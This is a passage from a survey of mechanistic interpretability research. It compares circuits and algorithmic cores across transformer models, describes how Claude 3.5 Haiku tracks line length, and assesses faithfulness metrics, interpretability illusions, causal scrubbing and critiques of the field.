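In a 24-layer model that Muşat trained on four-step chains, heads appeared one at a time, and each new head relied on those already there. This may explain why the circuits aren't as short as possible, since training seems to extend whatever circuit already works, even if starting again would give a shorter one. The models also had far more layers than the task needs, so each useful head could end up in any of several layers.

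Even a three-layer model can develop any of three induction circuits, and *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines how the starting weights determine which one develops. An induction circuit needs heads in two different layers, so the three circuits presumably correspond to the three ways of choosing two layers.

### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for agreement in the information that models use instead of in their components. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a layer's activity that a task depends on and that recurs across training runs. To find it, Schiffman records the layer's activity on many inputs as the rows of a matrix $H$, and the sensitivity of the answers to that activity as the rows of a matrix $J$. The decomposition

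$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

then ranks directions by how much the activity varies along them and how much that variation affects the answer. The core consists of the top $r$ directions, $H^\top U_r$. To test whether the core is necessary and sufficient, Schiffman removes either the core or everything else.

The simplest test used three one-layer transformers with unrelated weights that predicted a sequence of four symbols. The sequence was a Markov chain, meaning each symbol's probability depends only on the one before. Each model had a three-dimensional core in its 64-dimensional activity, and the cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. But after a linear change of coordinates, the cores matched with correlations near 0.99. Changes in each core's state from one symbol to the next also reproduced the mathematical properties of the true chain.

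This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any model that represents the four symbols separately would probably pass both tests. A model has to keep the symbols apart, and any four points that span three dimensions can be moved onto any other four by shifting, rotating and stretching. Predicting the average next point from the current one then gives back the chain's probabilities.

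Three two-layer transformers trained to add modulo 53 all developed cores in which adding 1 amounts to a rotation, but they used different frequencies. As training continued with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions and eventually included nearly all 26 possible frequencies. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, so the additional ones were redundant. The number of frequencies a researcher finds can therefore depend on when training stopped.

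Schiffman also tested six language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction in the later layers controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. In one example, reversing the activity along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Activity along these directions correlated between models at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 across families. Yao and colleagues similarly found that the main attention head in Pythia-1B carries the subject's grammatical number along one dimension.

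The six models also completed the sentence about Mary and John in partly the same way. Schiffman found one core at the second "John" and another at the last token, and reversing either one changed the answer to the wrong name. A linear map described how changes in the first core affected the second. A map from a different model predicted 60 per cent of the effect on average, compared with 77 per cent for the model's own map. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the single grammar direction, because it concerns how information moves between two places.

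### Different circuits, same core

Muşat and Schiffman reached such different conclusions because Muşat compared which head in which layer performs each step, while Schiffman compared the information the answer depends on. Schiffman counted two models as alike if a linear map could convert one's core into the other's. Each retrieval model must at some point hold the items along its chain, so the three models could have matching cores even though different heads put the information there. This is a prediction, because Schiffman didn't test retrieval models.

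Models that share a core also don't necessarily use the same algorithm. Clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles but combine the points differently. Similarly, two models could each store whether a subject is singular or plural along a single direction but identify the subject in different ways.

Some apparent differences between circuits come from the search process. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. All the circuits were for one task, copying a token from an earlier sequence, but the researchers varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times. The searches returned different connections, which suggested that the models handle rare and common tokens differently.

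However, connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that most conditions shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The method can detect real differences. When the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, it distinguished the circuits for each. Finding different heads or connections is therefore not enough to show that two models work differently. Researchers also have to test whether the parts are interchangeable, which is harder between two models than within one.

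### Comparing explanations without writing them down

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare two models' algorithms without first identifying them. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other.

In practice, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. They then check whether a model's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variant or to that of the other model. If $p$ is the proportion of comparisons in which its own variant is closer, the score is

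$$1 - |2p - 1|.$$

If the two models use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it is closer three quarters of the time, the score is 0.5, and if it is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the score on 600 transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The models used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of models that used the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, but pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting one averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

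They then applied it to the task about Mary and John. Earlier circuit studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. The scores matched this split, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. On this task, a researcher could therefore study Pythia-160M and expect the explanation to hold for Pythia-2.8b.

The low score between families is harder to interpret because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training text and architecture, which could make their internal activity less similar even if they used the same algorithm. The test on language models didn't include two models from the same family that were known to use different algorithms, which would have helped separate these effects. Schiffman's shared cores don't contradict the low score, because they leave out all activity that doesn't affect the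 answer and because Schiffman didn't include Pythia.

### How a larger model keeps track of line length

None of this shows whether the kinds of strategy found in small models also occur in commercial ones. The most detailed evidence comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents have line breaks at a fixed width, and the model learns to predict them. It receives tokens, not letters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were, and whether the next word will fit.

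The model stores the character count along a twisting curve rather than as one number that grows along the line. When the researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed this curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A simple probe for a single growing number still explained 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count after an early layer, even though the model doesn't store the count in that form.

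A curve that bends through six dimensions is a good compromise because it keeps neighbouring counts distinct without needing large values. If 150 counts lay along a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest would need enormous values. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

The model also uses the curve to compare the count with the line width. It stores the width of a previous line on a similar curve at the newline token. Attention heads called boundary heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads then attend strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full.

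A single circle shows the principle. Suppose count $i$ is at angle $wi$ and width $k$ at angle $wk$. If a head rotates the count forward by $\epsilon$ characters, its attention score is proportional to

$$\cos(w(k-i-\epsilon)).$$

With $\epsilon = 5$ and a width of 60, the score peaks at a count of 55. If the model stored both quantities as plain numbers, their product would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line. Like the modular-addition networks, which need several circles, Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets, because one head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

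The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. The model stores these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

### Testing the character count

Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that hold the character count from an early layer. This substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a newline. As a control, they also removed random directions.

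The researchers also changed the count directly. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. Replacing the average activity for 42 characters with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to do this. This is good causal evidence that the model uses the curve, although the test covers a single prompt.

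Some of the counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in files that list changes to computer code they also attend to the marker "@@". In a third test, the researchers inserted this marker into the prompt about aluminium without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few highly disruptive pairs were mostly related to code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to affect the prediction more.

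The count is a rough estimate that many heads build together. Each head uses the previous newline as an attention sink for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. It estimates the number of characters by counting about four per token and correcting for unusually short or long words. The bracket model also combines a sink with spread-out attention, but its sink sets a threshold instead of helping to measure distance. Among other things, the study doesn't explain how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines.

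The resemblance to modular addition is closer. A set of circles with different frequencies describes Haiku's curve almost as well as the best possible choice of dimensions. But character counts don't wrap around the way numbers on a clock do, and the task requires only a rough estimate of where the line ends. The two cases share a way of representing and comparing numbers, but not a complete algorithm.

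### The same curve in an open model

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Three dimensions captured 96.8 per cent of the variation in the model's average character counts. Removing those dimensions greatly increased its line-break errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. The paper also cites work that found such curves in other open models.

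Next, they trained Llama to make the curve more like an ideal helix, without giving it the correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied just the improved curve into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The training must therefore have helped mostly by changing something other than the curve, so the curve is only part of the mechanism.

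The same study trained Llama on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama answers them with the base-10 addition mechanism mentioned earlier, which places numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12. Making these circles more regular raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, but copying only the improved circles into the original model again had almost no effect.

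Line length can also be used to compare large and small models directly. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, learns to predict line breaks. Looking for the curve in that model would show whether it requires a large model.

### The eight cases in other models

Among the eight strategies described earlier, broad effects such as attention sinks and self-repair recur more reliably than the exact components that produce them. Several comparisons below concern a related behaviour and don't repeat the original experiment.

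| Strategy | Where researchers traced it | Other models examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing content on punctuation | Pythia-2.8b; GPT-2 small trained on logic puzzles | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, Gemma-2 2B | Mixed: clear signs in DeepSeek on one test, little in Gemma |
| Attending to the first token | GPT-2 small | Many families, up to 405 billion parameters | Very common, but different components produce it |
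| Copy suppression and self-repair | GPT-2 small | Pythia, Llama and a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model | Weaker copy suppression in Pythia; self-repair common but usually partial |
| Erasing an earlier head's output | GELU-4L | OPT, Llama, Qwen | Related removal of other content, mostly by MLPs |
| Entropy neurons | GPT-2 | Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma, Llama 2 7B | Present, but they depend on LayerNorm to different degrees |
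| Averaging to judge bracket depth | A sparse code model | Small dense code models | Same failure on long lists; cause not confirmed |
| Adding by rotation | One-layer transformers | Hundreds of retrained networks; Llama-3.1-8B | Circles common but not universal; ways of combining them vary |
| Searching a tree backward | A six-layer transformer | Models trained on star graphs and general graphs | Signs of backward search in some; merging of partial paths in others |

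## How far these explanations can be trusted

Researchers can find a strategy in several models and still describe it incorrectly in all of them. An explanation of a mechanism is doubtful if a different explanation passes the same tests, if its score drops sharply when a detail of the test changes, or if the model doesn't make the mistakes that the mechanism would cause.

### Many explanations of one network

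*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. Checking every candidate required a tiny network, so the researchers used one with two hidden layers of three neurons each and no attention. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates. A neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose its value is the sum of the two inputs:

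| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Counted as 1 if above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | OR |
| Counted as 1 if above 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND |

The 85 circuits had 535.8 readings each on average, or about 45,500 in total.

They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They tested each placement of the steps with interchange interventions. A placement passed if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding neurons. In total, 159 placements passed, including some for each algorithm.

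Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding more gates made no clear difference. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

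The counts probably overstate the disagreement. XOR has only four cases, so circuits can pass the test easily. The search also didn't require circuits to be minimal, so some may differ only by a part that does nothing. But saying that a neuron computes OR is a different claim from saying that it computes AND, and picking the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right. Méloux and colleagues point out that one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

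Bayat Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits with different connections in real language models. They suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This is a partial answer, because it helps show where a computation happens but not what it is. The dispute over whether networks combine reorderings with matrices or cosets is more encouraging about identifying the computation, because a third account explained why both earlier explanations had fitted.

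### What a faithfulness score measures

Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing names recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable choices and got very different scores:

- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, raised the score. When they also kept each connection only at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100 per cent. This version matches the original claim most closely, and it means that the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
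- Replacing values with those from another sentence, called resample ablation, gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Using more sentences to calculate the averages raised the score.
- The score was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters, as two invented sentences show:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
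|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | 89% or 137.5% |

Dividing the circuit's average difference by the full model's gives 89 per cent, while averaging the percentages for the two sentences gives 137.5. Wang and colleagues used the first method. The second gave much higher scores for their circuit, with a few sentences scoring in the tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model's difference on them was close to zero. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if it overshoots on some sentences and falls short on others.

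Later work found similar problems. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M with a logit difference 3.48 times the full model's. Bayat Makou and colleagues raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points by keeping all of a component's outgoing connections instead of only those the search had selected.

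Some of this variation is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer built from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with the one from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only under the first test. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once that circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

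Zero ablation of the name circuit tests both how the model predicts that a name should come next and how it selects which name, while the averages that Wang and colleagues used test only the selection. A score is meaningful if researchers say which of these they want to explain.

This defence doesn't cover the order of averaging, which has nothing to do with the question. For that choice, the spread across sentences is more informative than either average. Some newer studies check several methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with averages instead of zeros. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same heads by removal and by patching in both directions.

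### Parts that mislead when read alone

Judging whether brackets match is harder when there are several types. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. A programmer would keep a list of the brackets still open, called a stack, and check each closing bracket against the latest entry. Earlier researchers found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last unclosed bracket.

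Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that such a pattern is only one of many possibilities. Their theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth. Once a pair of brackets has closed, it has no bearing on what comes next. To predict perfectly at every length, the second layer must therefore make the pair's contributions cancel (under a mild condition on the value matrix):

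$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\,v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\,v_{\text{close}} = 0.$$

Here $s$ is the attention score that a later closing bracket gives to each member of the pair, and $v$ is the value vector with its mean subtracted. Only the products of $s$ and $v$ matter, so a head could attend equally to both brackets and give them opposite values, or attend twice as much to the opening bracket and make its value half as long. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly over the whole text can do the task at any length. LayerNorm rescales the attention output in this design, so dividing by the number of tokens does not cause errors, as it does in the sparse code model that miscounts long lists.

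A second theorem shows that deleting weights outside one chosen weight matrix can almost always turn a large enough random transformer into a close copy of either of two smaller transformers with different functions. The chosen matrix ends up identical in both copies, so inspecting it alone could not reveal which function the network computes.

Ordinary training also produced this variety. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starts, and all reached at least 97 per cent accuracy. They then compared the models' attention patterns on the same text by summing the squared differences. The average sum was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. Restricting the first layer as in the theorem cut the average to 0.24, so the variety depends heavily on how much freedom the architecture allows.

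These results are evidence against interpreting an attention map or a weight matrix by itself. Wen and colleagues say the results don't contradict work that traces a whole circuit. The cancellation rule is itself an explanation, and it applies to all the perfect solutions the theorem covers, however different their attention looks. Training models to follow the rule more closely also improved their accuracy on sequences about 16 times longer than those in training.

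Explanations of single neurons can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated each neuron in BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. For neuron 221 in the last layer, these sentences followed a different pattern in each source. Those from a question-and-answer site were questions about what songs meant, those from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels had characters taking things out of pockets and cases.

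Two people looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in BERT. They agreed that there was a pattern for 80 per cent of neurons, compared with 14 per cent of random sets of sentences. But they also found patterns for 82 per cent of random directions in BERT's internal space, which have no special role in the network. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

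Each collection of text occupies its own region of the model's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction will therefore have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several collections, and a wider range of text did change the description of attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 small.

### An intervention that creates its own effect

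Even causal experiments can give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that affects patching along a single direction, the method used to test the sentiment direction.

Suppose a component's output has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the input, but no later component reads it. The second strongly affects the answer, but it is always 0. Patching the whole output from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) does nothing. Now patch only along the diagonal direction $d = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

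$$(1,0) - (0.5,\,0.5) + (-0.5,\,-0.5) = (0,-1).$$

The second coordinate is now −1, so the answer changes. The experiment seems to show that the model stores the relevant information along $d$, although it never uses that route in normal operation.

In the name-completion task, patching one direction in an MLP of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while patching the entire MLP activation slightly raised it, according to figures quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). That paper adds that checking for unnaturally large values won't catch this discrepancy, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full patch.

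Comparing the two patches exposes this illusion. The comma experiments in Pythia-2.8b used both and got similar results, so they are unlikely to be affected by it. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of directional patching reply that the directions it finds still let researchers predict and control the model. This is a good reason to use the method as a tool, but it doesn't establish that the method shows how the model normally works.

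### Selection and recall

Researchers tend to publish the behaviours they managed to explain. The studies of single circuits described here don't count failed attempts, but studies that examined every network or weight give some idea of how common failure is. Most of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to add had no clear circles, and most of the nonzero weights in the sparse code model had no reliable rule. Such studies are a better guide to how much researchers can explain than a successful circuit chosen after the fact.

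Researchers also keep studying the same few tasks, which causes problems when AI systems do the analysis. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave the components of six published circuits to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. The agent ran its own experiments to work out what each component does, and its answers matched the published ones fairly well.

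When the researchers asked Claude directly about the name-completion circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles from memory, though it had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. To find out whether Claude was using the experiments, they mixed the results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy barely changed until more than about 70 per cent of the results were shuffled, then dropped sharply. If Claude had relied only on memory, shuffling would not have lowered its accuracy, so it did use the evidence. Its steady accuracy before that point could reflect either memory or an ability to draw correct conclusions from noisy results.

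Agreement with published answers is an imperfect standard because those answers can be wrong. One attention head in Pythia-160M was labelled a "previous-token head", but in 150 ordinary texts it gave the previous token the most attention only 42 per cent of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answer in advance. If two heads perform the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groupings of heads scored 0.02 to 0.21 on five tasks, compared with −0.18 to −0.28 for random groupings. The human explanations therefore capture some real structure, but the groups are far from cleanly separated.

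### Stricter tests

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced the swapping test that the sparse models' circuits did not fully pass. The test checks what an explanation says about the parts of the model it includes, as well as whether the parts it leaves out matter.

Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether the first or second is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. To test this on the input (5, 0, 7), one can replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because both first numbers are greater than 3. C's output can be taken from any input. If A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 6, replacing its output may change the answer and expose the mistake. Mean ablation of everything outside the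 circuit would miss the mistake, because it leaves A's output unchanged.

The full procedure works backward from the output and swaps in as many values from other inputs at once as the explanation allows. Redwood Research prefers these values to zeros or averages because they keep each component's normal range of behaviour and remove only its connection to the current input.

One of its test cases was a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. In the proposed explanation, one head computes the proportion of parentheses that are open, and later heads use it to check that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. This works at any length because equal numbers always give a proportion of one half. Another head checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero.

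Gao and colleagues found that even one condition of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The account of backward search in trees passed causal scrubbing on short paths. But Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't rule out every wrong explanation, because it checks only whether the network treats inputs as equivalent in the way the explanation implies. All 159 placements in the XOR network had passed a related swapping test.

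Bayat Makou and colleagues state that many published circuits are not both sufficient and necessary under strict tests. In support, they cite *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which sets out formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, contains most of it and has no unnecessary parts, and applies them to six circuits.

Researchers can test an explanation without choosing an ablation by using it to predict a new failure, then running the unaltered model on inputs that weren't used to build the explanation. The clearest success is the prediction that the sparse code model would fail on long lists, which it did. Such a prediction is most convincing when it doesn't also follow from rival explanations.

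### What small-model work is worth

One argument for studying small models is that the results will also apply to large ones, which are harder to analyse. This seems to hold for name completion in the Pythia models. But Sun and Toneva cite work showing that larger Pythia models use more components for the same algorithm, so a list of the heads a small model uses won't apply to a larger one, even when the description of the algorithm's steps does.

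Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that full reverse engineering is the wrong goal. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce to a paragraph the behaviour of a large model, whose weights can fill terabytes. A shorter account would have to leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

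In their essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's record, citing a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The study took months, and the components it identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to detect and change traits such as honesty.

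The argument about compression is persuasive against a complete account of a large model, but weaker against an account of one behaviour, which doesn't have to summarise everything else. The bracket average even revealed rare failures that ordinary testing might have missed. The critics' preferred method also has some of the problems above, since a direction can change a model's output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, disputes the pessimism about the field's record and says the number of successes is rising fast.

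A third position, the pragmatic view of 2025, judges interpretability by what it helps people do. Méloux and colleagues present it as one response to their results, since it may not matter that several explanations give conflicting accounts of a network's mechanism if they all predict and control its behaviour. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

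A practical test of this kind contributed to Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give less priority to sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activity into candidate features. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The weakness of the pragmatic standard is that explanations can agree on every tested input but disagree on a new one, where it matters which is right.

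The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues describes six research programmes with different trade-offs. They include pragmatic interpretability, which uses substitute tasks to develop safety measures, and ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete understanding. Barez and colleagues don't favour either of these two. The field still has no standard framework for judging mechanistic claims, so they propose a common one with five dimensions. They say it isn't clear whether current methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural testing misses, and they list false confidence from a partial or incorrect explanation among the risks of relying on these methods.
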